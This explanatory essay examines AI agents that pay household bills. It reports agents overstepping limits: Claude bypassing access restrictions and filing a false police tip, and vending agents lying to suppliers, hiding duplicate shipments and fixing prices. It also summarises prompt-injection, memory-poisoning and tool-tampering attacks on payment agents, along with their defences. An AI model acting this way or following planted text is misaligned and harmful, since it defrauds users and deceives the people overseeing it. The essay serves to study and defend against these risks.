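Employees caused some of the losses by goading Claudius into selling tungsten cubes for less than it had paid. Claudius made other mistakes largely on its own. When someone offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, it didn't take the offer. For a time, it also told customers to send payments to a Venmo account it had made up. An agent that can make up an account to receive money could presumably also make one up when paying, and so send money to the wrong payee.

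Anthropic concluded that "we would not hire Claudius", but thought that better models and a better setup could fix most of the failures. In the second phase, Anthropic gave Claudius newer models and software to keep track of customers, and made it research prices and delivery times before quoting them. Anthropic also opened machines in New York and London. It reported that weeks with a negative profit margin had largely disappeared by the end of the phase.

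The company changed the models and the setup together, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from each. If most of it came from the setup, a household could get much better results from the same model by giving it better tools and procedures.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that legal trouble and human manipulation remained problems even after the shop became profitable. Claudius was ready to agree a price in advance for a large delivery of onions, until an employee pointed out that US law has banned trading in onion futures since 1958. A spending limit would not have caught this mistake, because the price could have been reasonable.

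Andon Labs had agents running seven real vending machines by August 2025, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). It later tried a café in Stockholm, where Google's Gemini lost $6,000 before a GPT model replaced it, according to ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation*. The loss is weak evidence about payment errors, because ZenML's summary doesn't break it down and plenty of cafés lose money under human managers.

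### Buying from whoever answers first

Unlike a shopkeeper agent, a household's agent mostly buys rather than sells. In November 2025 Microsoft researchers released Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market in which some agents act for customers and others for businesses. A customer's agent might have to find a restaurant that serves particular dishes and has outdoor seating. It searches for suitable places, messages them, compares their offers and pays with imaginary money, as in Vending-Bench.

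The researchers tested then-current models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The best ones made nearly optimal choices when the search tool returned the right businesses, but did worse when they had to find good options themselves. All the models tended to accept the first proposal they received. A business gained 10 to 30 times as much from answering quickly as from making a better offer.

The agent's only mistake here is choosing a worse deal than it could have found. It understands the customer, pays the right business the right amount and stays within its budget. The customer is unlikely to notice the mistake, because the statement doesn't show the better offers.

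Much stronger models have appeared since, so the size of this effect may have changed a lot. Ordinary software could also reduce the bias fairly easily, for example by making the agent collect five offers before it can accept one. Microsoft's researchers also tested deliberate manipulation, which is a separate problem.

### Fifty-two million tokens to a stranger

The most widely reported mistaken transfer by an AI agent happened in February 2026. Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, had given his agent, Lobstar Wilde, a wallet containing $50,000 in SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain, and told it to turn the money into $1 million. According to the cryptocurrency news site ForkLog, strangers then created a token with the agent's name and gave the agent about 5% of the supply.

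A user on X asked the agent for 4 SOL, supposedly to treat an uncle who had caught tetanus from a lobster. The agent sent its entire holding of the new token, about 52.4 million.

Whale Alert's *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent ~53M LOBSTAR* (2026) values the transfer at $441,788, while ForkLog and Sikder's *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* (2026) put it at about $250,000. Both estimates multiply the number of tokens by a market price, but selling 5% of an obscure token at once usually brings in much less. The recipient sold part of the tokens for about $40,000. Pash's loss was a windfall, separate from the $50,000 he had put in.

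Blockchain records confirm the transfer and the sale, but they can't show what went wrong inside the agent. There are two main explanations:

- The agent got the units wrong. Sikder reports that it sent 1,000 times as many tokens as it intended, which would fit a misplaced decimal point.
- The agent lost track of what it owned. The Bitcoin Street Journal's *AI agent Lobstar Wilde accidentally gifts $441K in memecoins to user* (2026) attributes the error to a crash that erased the agent's knowledge of its balance but left its wallet working. The agent then mistook everything it held for a recent purchase and gave it all away.

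Checking units would help with the first problem, and reading the balance from the blockchain before each transfer would help with the second. A limit of a few hundred dollars, enforced by the wallet, would have stopped the transfer either way if it counted the new token as well as SOL.

The stranger told the story about the lobster to get money out of the agent, so the case involves some manipulation. But the stranger asked for only 4 SOL, and under either explanation, sending such an enormous amount was the agent's own mistake.

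People make mistakes like this too. In 2021 an employee of the exchange Crypto.com who was processing a refund of A$100 typed an account number into the amount field and sent a customer in Australia about A$10.5 million. The company took seven months to notice. These two accidents show that both software and people can send absurd sums when nothing checks the amount, but not which is more reliable, because nobody knows how many payments each handled correctly.

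### Agents that go beyond their instructions

An agent may understand an instruction, have the right information and still do something its user didn't allow. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups several such cases into four categories. Claude ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required an access token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to escape the limits of its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

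Submitting a form is the closest of these to making a payment, because both involve filling in fields and pressing a button, and the result may be impossible to undo. In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a local police department a false tip about a homicide, writing that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area", according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). An agent that does this could also submit an order it was only supposed to prepare.

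In the case of the data behind a fee, Claude treated a restriction as an obstacle to finishing the task, though it didn't overspend. An agent that treats a spending rule the same way might split a payment to stay under a limit or use a second card when the first one fails.

Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal, and none of the four categories involves taking anyone's money. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company still cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. The examples show that agents sometimes exceed their authority with no attacker involved, but they were selected, so they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

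One estimate of the rate comes from *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's documentation of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's monitoring found the model getting around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions. A completion is a single model output, and an agent may need many to finish one errand. If paying a bill took 50 completions and each carried the full 0.01% risk, the agent would get around a restriction in about 0.5% of errands.

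The true rate for paying bills could easily be lower, because the 0.01% is an upper limit and an agent has no reason to get around a restriction unless something blocks its way. It could also be higher, because monitoring counts only the cases it detects.

Agents in the vending machine tests overstepped in another way. Claude Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had really paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged the lower amounts. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for. Grok 4.7 refused most refunds and wrote in its own notes that it should hide duplicate shipments. Andon Labs had told the models that it would judge them solely on their final bank balance, which gave them a reason to lie, though it didn't give them permission to do so.

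When agents ran competing vending machines, some also fixed prices. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, still lied to suppliers but rejected collusion each of the roughly thirty times it considered it, so developers can apparently reduce at least some of this behaviour.

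None of this would show up as a payment error, because an agent that lies to get a discount saves its owner money, at least until the supplier discovers the lie.

### Two hundred payments at 0.5%

Suppose an agent gets 0.5% of payments wrong, or one in 200. This is an illustrative rate, five times the one assumed earlier. A household that makes ten payments a month reaches 200 payments in 20 months. If each payment succeeds or fails independently of the others, the chance that all 200 are right is 0.995 multiplied by itself 200 times, which gives:

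*chance of at least one mistake = 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 63%*

An agent that is right 99.5% of the time is therefore more likely than not to make a mistake within two years. At one error in 1,000 payments, the chance falls to about 18%. Mistakes accumulate much faster for an agent that trades. The average Robinhood agent account performed around 200 actions a day by the calculation above, so at a 0.5% error rate it would make about one mistake a day. However, a mistaken price lookup costs far less than a mistaken trade.

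This is why a high score on a single attempt can be misleading. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested whether models answer easy questions correctly every time. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The test has 544 questions in 136 groups, each with one original question and three close variants. Each of 18 models attempted every question six times, without tools such as web search.

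The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each. On this stricter measure, the same five models averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. The gaps between models also widened. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on single tries but by 29.4 points when every answer had to be right.

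The 14% shortfall is not an estimate of how often agents pay wrongly, because the test had no payment tasks and the researchers chose questions that had already fooled at least one model. People also found the questions harder than the test's name suggests. Without calculators or other tools, they answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, so the best models did better than a typical person on a single try.

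The kinds of mistake are still relevant to an agent that reads bills. Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of wrong answers to errors in visual perception, such as miscounting objects in a picture. An agent that gets the amount due as text from the utility's software avoids this problem, but one that reads a photographed or scanned bill doesn't. Many of the wrong answers were nearly right, often off by one or wrong in a single element.

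The harm from one wrong digit in a payment depends on where the digit is. Reading $142.60 as $142.80 costs 20 cents, while a wrong digit in the account number could send the whole payment to a stranger. The international account numbers that European banks use contain two check digits, which catch any single wrong digit before the money leaves. Ordinary US account numbers have no common equivalent.

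### When mistakes have the same cause

The 63% figure assumes that the chance of a mistake on each payment is independent of the others. Real mistakes often share a cause, as the results of Humanity's First Exam show. If the five best models had an independent 97% chance of getting each answer right, they would have given 16 correct answers in a row only about 60% of the time. They did so 86% of the time, mainly because a model that got a question right once usually got it right again. The failures were concentrated on fewer questions, some of which a model got wrong on all six attempts.

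An agent that pays bills could behave similarly. If it misreads the layout of one company's bill in January, it may misread the same layout in February. Suppose the household pays ten companies once a month for 20 months, and 0.5% of payments are wrong on average. The table shows how much the results depend on the source of the mistakes.

| Source of the mistakes | Chance of at least one wrong payment | Wrong payments if anything goes wrong |
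|---|---|---|
| Each payment fails independently | 63% | 1.6 on average |
| Each company's bills have a 0.5% chance of confusing the agent every time | 5% | About 20 |
| There is a 0.5% chance of a fault that affects every payment | 0.5% | 200 |

Every row has the same long-run average of one wrong payment per household. When the errors share a cause, most households never have a problem, but an unlucky household has many. A trial with a few dozen customers could easily miss such a fault.

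Whether this is better or worse for the household depends on how quickly someone notices. If the household spots the first wrong payment to the electricity company and fixes the cause, it avoids the other 19, and the expected number of wrong payments in the second row falls from 1 to 0.05. Catching an independent mistake doesn't prevent the next one. An agent with a few repeated faults is therefore better than one that errs at random for a household that reads its statements, but riskier for a household that never looks.

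Shared causes also limit how much a second AI agent can help by checking the first, even if it comes from another company. A checker that missed a random 10% of the first agent's mistakes would cut the error rate from 0.5% to 0.05%. But different companies' models often fail on the same questions. In one group of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, even though the models came from three different companies.

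A simple rule in ordinary software doesn't have this weakness. If the wallet pauses any electricity payment more than three times the previous one, it will stop the $1,426 payment no matter how many models misread the bill. But the rule will miss smaller errors, such as paying $160 on a $142.60 bill, and it may delay payment of a genuine bill after a very cold month.

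## How outsiders can trick an agent into paying

A household that watches its agent pay bills for a year learns roughly how often the agent makes mistakes. That rate is a poor guide to how the agent will cope with a criminal, because a criminal looks for a message that makes the agent fail and can then send that message to thousands of people.

Prompt injection works because a language model receives the user's request, the developer's rules and whatever the agent has just read as one stretch of text. Developers can label the parts and train the model to respect the labels, but this doesn't guarantee that the model will treat an emailed invoice as information rather than as instructions. The agent can't ignore the email, since it needs the amount and perhaps the account number to pay the bill.

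A criminal can write text that tricks an agent with payment authority into sending them money, and the household may not find out until it reads its account statement.

### Text, memory and tools

To steal the household's electricity payment, a criminal could plant text in an email, web page or anything else the agent reads while paying this month's bill. If the agent keeps notes between tasks, a false note that the utility has changed its bank details could redirect every later payment, even after the household deletes the email that led to it. The criminal could also control a tool the agent uses or pose as a company it deals with, in which case the agent may reason correctly from false information.

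Mao and colleagues sort the threats to financial agents into five groups: the agent's integrity, transaction authorisation, trust between agents, market manipulation and regulatory compliance. They also trace 12 routes by which a failure in one part of a system causes harm in another. Seven of these could lead to a wrong payment. For each route, they separate direct evidence, such as an incident or experiment, from support they derived by combining other work.

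| Route | What happens | Direct sources | Derived sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt to transaction | Text the agent reads triggers a signed payment | 3 | 0 |
| Tool to reasoning | A tool supplies false data and the agent decides wrongly | 3 | 0 |
| Tool to transaction | A tool changes the payment after the agent has decided correctly | 3 | 1 |
| Supply chain to integrity | A tampered plug-in silently alters transactions | 2 | 2 |
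| Prompt to key | Text makes the agent misuse its signing key | 1 | 3 |
| Collusion to escrow | Agents that judge whether a seller delivered conspire to release the buyer's money | 2 | 4 |
| Model to authorisation | A flaw planted during training defeats the spending check | 1 | 3 |

Mao and colleagues consider the top four routes the most immediate risks and the bottom two more speculative. They sometimes apply the label "direct" too generously. For collusion, the sources they label direct are a commerce protocol and a proposed standard, which describe how escrow should work but don't show anyone cheating it. They list false memories under the agent's integrity, not as a separate route.

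### Paying bills in a simulated bank

AgentDojo, a test released in 2024, has a banking section in which an agent manages a simulated account. The section combines each of 16 ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill, with each of nine attacker goals, for 144 pairs. An attack succeeds if the agent carries out the attacker's goal.

In October, *The Same Zero* (2026) reported results for all 144 pairs, each tested with four styles of attack, for a total of 576 trials per defence. The agent ran on DeepSeek-chat, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

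| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 86.6% |
| Stronger written warnings to the model | 1.9% | 87.7% |
| The researchers' own check on risky actions | 0.5% | 79.7% |
| Removing tools the task doesn't seem to need | 0.0% | 25.0% |

Warnings stopped more than half of the attacks here, with no downside. Removing tools stopped all of them, but the agent then failed at three-quarters of its tasks, which few households would accept.

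Some newer models do better even without a defence. In *aiAuthZ*, Kodathala (2026) tested Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3 Flash on 20 banking pairs each, and none of the attacks succeeded. But 20 trials are too few to establish that the attack success rate is very low. If attacks on a model succeeded 14% of the time, there would still be about a one in 20 chance that all 20 would fail.

Fable 5 also completed none of the users' tasks when an attack was present, although it completed all of them otherwise. An attacker who can't steal from such an agent may still be able to stop it from paying the user's bills.

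A much smaller test from November had a worse result. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) describes three banking tasks, each run twice with an attack. The agent sent simulated money to the attacker in four of the six runs, with or without a scanner meant to catch hostile text. In the other two, it never opened the transaction history that contained the attack. It paid every time it read the hostile text, so an attack success rate of 67% would make the agent look safer than it was.

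### Attackers who rewrite the message

AgentDojo's standard attacks use fixed wording, but a criminal can rewrite a message that fails. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) automated this in *AutoDojo* by having a second language model rewrite the attacks. The model received only each version's success rate as feedback and had six rounds to improve the wording.

On GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024, a filter called PIGuard blocked every fixed attack but let through 28% of the rewritten ones. Claude Haiku 4.5, from late 2025, was much harder to fool. Fixed attacks worked on it only 0.3% of the time without any defence, and rewritten attacks worked 1.5% of the time against a defence called DRIFT. Better models help a lot, but a defence that blocks every old attack may still let new ones through.

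How much the user's request leaves open also affects whether an attack succeeds. Ma and colleagues compared requests that give every detail, requests that leave details such as the amount to a document, and open-ended requests to follow a document's instructions, such as "do everything on my to-do list". With no defence, fixed attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 87.5% of the time for the open-ended requests, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for the two more precise kinds. But people want agents largely so that they don't have to spell everything out. A request such as "Pay the bill in my inbox" leaves the amount, and perhaps the payee, to whoever wrote the bill.

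People can also search for weaknesses by hand. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models from late 2025. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent's final answer also hid it from the user.

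Contestants knew exactly what the agent was doing and which action they had to trigger, but real criminals often wouldn't. Most of the models also ran with extended reasoning switched off. The rates may therefore overstate the danger from a single hostile email. But as with accidental errors, the risk adds up over many attempts. At a rate of 0.5%, 200 independent attempts would give a 63% chance of at least one success.

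Attackers can also reuse what works, so one success makes others more likely. Contestants found strategies that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several families of models. A criminal could practise on a private copy of a popular agent, then send the message that worked to everyone who uses that agent.

These models are now several generations old. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the organisers have repeated the competition with newer models, most recently in August, and its scenarios include unintended financial transactions.

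### False claims in a shop's listing

In January, Debi and Zhu (*Whispers of Wealth*, 2026) tested AP2, the payment protocol that uses signed mandates, with a shopping agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Hostile text changed the agent's product ranking every time, and malicious requests exposed another user's data in 20% of cases. The test used only ten trials of one task, buying basketball shoes.

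Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, ran a much larger set of tests on AP2's current version in September. The hostile text was in a shop's product descriptions, and it had three kinds of effect:

- In 90% of 50 trials, the agent looked up another user's payment details.
- In 56% of 50 trials, it put together an altered order, for example with a changed price or an item the shop had never displayed.
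- In 73.3% of 90 trials, it recommended a more expensive product because of a false claim about stock or about which model had replaced which.

The agents ran on Gemini Flash-Lite models, the small, cheap kind that AP2's sample agents use by default. The researchers also refined the wording of their attacks over three rounds. The lookup attack worked only 32% of the time in the first round, so the 90% rate is what a persistent attacker can achieve rather than what to expect from a typical hostile listing.

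The false claims are the hardest to defend against because they contain no instruction for a filter to catch. They worked on all 17 Google models in the test, at rates from 23.3% to 73.3%. Larger models were not immune, since the claims worked on Gemini 3.1 Pro 67.1% of the time, compared with 41.1% for GPT-5.5 and only 1.2% for Claude Opus 5. Opus 5 tended to check the claim with the shop or suggest a different product, which shows that a model can learn to question what a seller says.

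Louck and colleagues also tested Google's own consumer assistant. When they pasted a false claim into the chat, the assistant rejected it in all eight trials. When the assistant read the same claim on a web page, it recommended the expensive product in all 12 trials. It never did so after reading a control page without the claim. The assistant apparently scrutinized text from its own user more than text from a stranger's website, although a shopping agent should do the opposite.

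This kind of manipulation usually costs the user the difference in price, not the whole balance, and the user still receives a product. A false claim that the cheaper model is discontinued would probably fool many human shoppers too, but the study did not include a human group for comparison.

Redirecting the payment to a criminal is much worse, but AP2's signed conditions work well against it. Louck and colleagues checked manipulated orders against a list of approved payees and a price ceiling. The payee list rejected all 634 redirected payments, and the price ceiling rejected all 534 inflated prices. But the ceiling accepted all 597 orders in which the shop had added an item without changing the total. Developers also have to switch these conditions on, and AP2's sample agent for user-confirmed purchases leaves them empty.

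### A planted memory

*Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known experiments on false memories. Researchers at Princeton University and the Sentient Foundation tested ElizaOS, a framework for building agents that trade cryptocurrency and post on social media.

The researchers first tried an ordinary prompt injection. They gave an agent a wallet and an account on X, then replied to it with a request for money. The agent sent them 0.001 ether, worth roughly $2, on the real Ethereum network. The researchers owned the wallet, so nothing was stolen. Marking outside text as untrusted data stopped the attack.

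The same defence failed when the researchers planted a false record in the agent's memory. ElizaOS stored conversations from different users and apps together. The researchers inserted the record through the chat service Discord, where the agent seemed to be answering a harmless question. Later, when a user on X asked for a transfer, the agent sent the money to the researchers' address. The transfer took place on a test network, where the coins have no value.

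In a test with more than 500 attacks on cryptocurrency tasks, ordinary prompt injection almost never worked on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest model tested, but false memories worked 55.1% of the time. The agent had more reason to trust a record of its own past than a message from a stranger.

Extra training helped far more than warnings. Training a small open model, Qwen 2.5 14B, on examples that included false memories cut the success rate of attacks on one-step tasks from 85.1% to 1.7%. The model also became slightly better at its normal work.

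These scores come from 2025 models and may not match the rates for current ones. The test also put the false record directly into memory, so it measured only what happens after an attacker has managed to do that. Developers can make planting a false record harder by giving each user a separate memory and recording where each entry came from. The weakness in ElizaOS came partly from a decision about how to store memory, which a better model wouldn't have fixed.

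### Compromised tools and dishonest counterparties

Kodathala describes two real cases of tampered software. An email tool for agents had 15 harmless releases before someone added code that secretly sent out copies of messages. In the other, people downloaded tampered versions of LiteLLM, a program that connects software to language models, about 47,000 times in three hours. Similar tampering in a payment tool could change an account number after the agent had chosen the right one, though neither case, as Kodathala describes it, involved a payment.

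Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, looked for weaknesses of this kind in AP2. They listed 48 threats and rated eight as high risk, assuming the developer had added no protections. No complete public AP2 system existed, so they built their own and carried out attacks covering all eight high-risk threats.

In one attack, a user wanted a camera for no more than $50. A software update had weakened the agent's check on what it asked the user to sign. The merchant's listing and pricing tool then suggested that the purchase might need an allowance of up to $80. The agent drafted a permission for that amount with no restriction on the payee, and the user approved it. The merchant charged $80 for the same camera, and every signature was valid.

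In another attack, a merchant ran a tool on a shared platform under a name similar to a competitor's. The tool quoted correct prices, so nothing looked wrong, but it also collected details of live purchases. The merchant then used those details to make requests that the company issuing payment credentials acted on.

Both attacks could succeed against a plausible system, but only if it was built with specific weaknesses. The camera purchase would have failed if ordinary software had compared the $80 with the user's $50 limit. Aviv and colleagues also list persuasion that persists in an agent's long-term memory, but don't rate it among their eight high risks.

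Sometimes the customer is dishonest. *FraudBench* (2026) tests agents that work for a bank against simulated customers who attempt fraud. In preliminary results from August, four models resisted the fraud in between 49.5% and 64.5% of 107 tasks. Gemini 3.6 Flash did best, and all four struggled most with money mules, people who pass on stolen money for someone else. These results show that the agents are easy to deceive, but not how to make a useful one, because the tests don't yet include honest customers and an agent that refused everyone would get a perfect score.

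### Thefts, stolen access and ordinary bugs

Confirmed cases of hostile text alone making an agent pay a thief are much harder to find than experiments that test this. Two well-known losses show why the cause of a loss matters.

In November 2024 a player won about $47,000 from Freysa, an agent instructed never to release its prize fund. Its developers charged people to try to talk it into paying. After 481 failed attempts, the winner misled the model about what its payment function did. Nobody broke into any system, and this was a game rather than a theft because the developers had invited the attempts.

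In March 2025 AIXBT, an agent that posts about cryptocurrency on X, lost about 55 ether, then worth roughly $106,000. Its operator said an intruder had got into the control panel and queued instructions, and that nobody had manipulated the AI itself. The blockchain shows the transfer, but it can't confirm the operator's explanation. If the operator is right, the intruder had the equivalent of a stolen password, and a model better at spotting hostile text might well have paid anyway, because the instructions came through a trusted channel.

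Lobstar Wilde's transfer of 52 million tokens fits neither description well, since the agent sent far more than the stranger had asked for.

Ordinary software flaws are a separate problem. *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (2026) describes weaknesses in the protocol that agents use for small cryptocurrency payments. These weaknesses let a buyer get a service without paying, or leave a buyer who has paid without the service. Developers have to fix them in the protocol and its software, because a better model would not remove them.

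Few thefts by manipulation have been confirmed, but that is only slightly reassuring. Until recently, few agents could pay without asking, and most hold little money. Victims may also never discover the cause. A household that finds a strange payment on its statement could easily blame a mistake by the agent, especially if the hostile text included an instruction to leave the payment out of the agent's report.

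### What the defences cost

The easiest defence is to mark outside text as data and tell the model not to obey it. This stopped the simple attack on ElizaOS, but it is unreliable. In Kodathala's test, two of 20 attacks on Gemini 3 Flash succeeded with this defence and none succeeded without it, though that difference could easily be chance.

A stronger approach is to keep untrusted text away from the decision to pay. CaMeL, a design that researchers at Google and elsewhere published in 2025, uses two models. One receives only the user's request and writes a plan, while the other reads outside text but can't use tools. Ordinary software carries out the plan and tracks where each piece of information came from. An email can therefore supply an amount, but it can't add a new payment to the plan. Ma and colleagues found CaMeL the most effective overall of the ten defences they tested, but on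 four of five models it caused the largest drop in ordinary tasks completed.

Two other designs, Progent and ROPE, interfere less with ordinary tasks, each reducing the share completed by at most seven percentage points. Progent limits which tools the agent may use for a given request, and ROPE allows a sensitive detail, such as a payee, only if it can trace that detail back to the user. *Bounded Agents* (2026) reports no successful attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 with either Progent or a similar system, though the agent completed only about 59% of its banking tasks while under attack.

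Kodathala's defence was an allowlist of known payees, enforced on a separate computer that the agent couldn't alter. It blocked all seven harmful actions that the two models attempted during the banking attacks, including payments and password changes. It also cut the completion rate for ordinary tasks from 100% to 80%, because it refused a legitimate payment to someone new. A household would have that problem mainly when it changed supplier or hired a new plumber.

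An external check works only if the agent has no other way to pay. When Kodathala left the built-in tools of two agent programs running alongside the check, the model used those tools and never consulted the check. Similarly, an agent with a restricted wallet can bypass its limits if the household has also given it the bank password.

Louck and colleagues' defence compares each order with what the shop displayed. It blocked the credential lookups and altered orders without rejecting any legitimate purchase. It can't verify claims about stock, so it asks the user to confirm when the agent picks the more expensive of two suitable products and the user hasn't set a budget. This check flagged all 68 orders that false claims had changed. It also interrupted 16 of 24 legitimate purchases of a more expensive product, but none of the eight in which the user had stated a budget.

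A defence that lets an agent act only on the user's own words is hard to apply to bills, because the amount has to come from the company. But the user could still specify the payee by saving the utility's account number once, outside the agent's memory, and letting the agent take only the amount from each bill. A hostile email might then make the agent overpay the electricity company, up to the wallet's spending limit, but it couldn't make the agent pay the attacker.

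## Whether human approval of each payment protects the user

Albu reports that Bank of America, under its chief executive Brian Moynihan, believes a person should still approve money leaving an account. There is a case for keeping that rule however good agents become. The user knows things that neither the agent nor the bank does, such as whether they ever hired the plumber who sent the invoice. A prompt also reaches them before the money leaves, when stopping a payment costs nothing. If a faulty update made a million agents overpay on the same morning, their users would see the strange requests and could reject them.

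Wagman writes that the safeguard of approving every purchase "will not last, and it shouldn't", and compares an agent that needs such approval to a faster checkout button. Payment systems assume that a person decides at the moment of payment. Wagman expects people to approve the instruction instead and leave the individual purchases to the agent. In *Visa thinks it’s a great idea for AI agents to shop* (Ortutay and Sweet, 2026), Visa's Jack Forestell predicts a similar change. Forestell expects most purchases to need approval at first, but after perhaps a thousand of them, the agent might ask, "Do you want me to just not check?"

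An agent that is only a faster checkout button can still be worth having. If it finds a household's ten bills each month and fills in the details, confirming the payments takes perhaps ten minutes. Wagman's objection is much stronger for an agent that makes hundreds of small purchases. In both cases, approval protects the user only if they can recognise a bad payment from the prompt and are still reading prompts when one arrives.

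### What the prompt leaves out

If the agent asks to send $1,426 to the electricity company, a user who remembers last month's bill will probably notice that the amount is wrong. A wrong payee is harder to spot, since few people know their utility's account number. But banks in the UK and the EU now check whether the name on a transfer matches the account, so the approval prompt can include a warning when it doesn't.

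Now suppose the household asks for a cheaper supplier, and the agent requests approval to pay one $95. The prompt shows the correct amount and payee. It doesn't show that a rival charges $80, because the agent took the first decent offer, as Microsoft's simulated shopping agents tended to do. It also leaves out the contract's $150 exit fee. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) identifies this as a problem that older consent screens didn't have: an agent's action may not contain the information a person needs to judge it.

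The agent may have read about the exit fee. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents on tasks in which one fact made an ordinary-looking action harmful. Even when a DeepSeek agent had to pass through the page containing that fact, it completed the harmful action in 39% to 87% of runs, depending on where the fact appeared. In three sets of runs, agents did the harm without telling the user 76.7%, 50.3% and 14.5% of the time, and did it after telling the user less than 2% of the time in each set. Each task contained a hidden harm, so these rates don't apply to ordinary errands, but they are a good reason not to rely on the agent's description of what it is about to do.

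An approval prompt can also misdescribe the payment. In February 2025 thieves tampered with the web application that staff at the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit used to approve transfers, so that it showed a routine transfer between the company's own wallets. Several people approved it, and their signatures gave the thieves control of about $1.5 billion. No AI agent was involved, but an agent that writes its own approval requests would create the same risk.

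The bank or wallet should therefore write the prompt, using the payment it is about to send. AP2's requirement that the user sign in an app without a language model serves this purpose. EU rules for online payments go further. The customer must see the amount and payee, and the approval code works only for that combination, so the payment fails if an agent or a thief changes either one afterwards. A prompt written this way deals well with false summaries, but it can't show the cheaper supplier, and it shows the exit fee only if the seller has to send its terms with the price.

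The approval prompt also has to reach the user by a route the agent can't use. An emailed confirmation link does little to protect the user from an agent that can open the household's inbox and click the link.

### How closely people look

People often don't read requests for permission. In a 2012 study of Android users by Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues, only 17% paid attention to the permissions an app requested during installation. But design makes a large difference. Felt and Devdatta Akhawe found in 2013 that people clicked through about a quarter of the Chrome browser's malware and phishing warnings, but 70% of its warnings about insecure connections.

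People also check less when they think a machine is checking for them, which psychologists call automation bias. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026) recounts a 1999 flight simulation in which people with an automated aid missed 41% of the problems that the aid failed to flag, while people without the aid missed 3%.

The most detailed recent data come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which at the time asked for approval of each action by default. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, rising to more than 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

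Anthropic thinks experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching the agent and intervening when something goes wrong, though it acknowledges that these users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. It argues against rules that require approval of every action. Watching works less well for payments because stopping the agent after an instant transfer doesn't bring the money back, whereas a programmer can usually stop the agent and undo its changes.

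People who are asked to approve every action don't necessarily check each one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't show whether users check them. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers work through a series of prompts, one of which contained a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked it only 13.6% of the time overall, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

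An automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Also requiring the tester's approval would have blocked only six more.

Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most prompts with the automated check. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose, and a payment of $1,426 is easier to judge than a line of code, so people approving payments from their own savings may well do better.

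But attention also seems to fade in real work. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code that agents had written. Their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points as they gained experience, and they wrote 22% fewer comments. Approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period, so the reviewers hadn't simply become more lenient overall. People may not notice that they are paying less attention, according to *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), which drew on a preliminary study of 12 people.

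Frequent prompts can also lead people to turn them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed the command but not its effect. A household that tires of confirming payments could give its agent the bank password, which would protect the household less than a wallet with a modest limit and no prompts.

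In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), Yan had 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervise a simulated assistant through a day that included a trip to the airport. The assistant attempted 11 actions that the day's tasks required and seven that they didn't, such as buying $12 travel insurance and a $25 lounge pass. Participants who had to decide on all 18 actions blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones, taking about eight seconds per decision. They approved the insurance 35% of the time and the lounge pass 32% of the time.

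Some participants may have decided they wanted the insurance, so their approvals weren't necessarily mistakes. They still did far better than Anthropic's testers, perhaps because Yan described each action in plain language and the session was short. More than a third of the actions were also unrequested, which gave participants a reason to stay alert that a household doesn't have when its agent is nearly always right.

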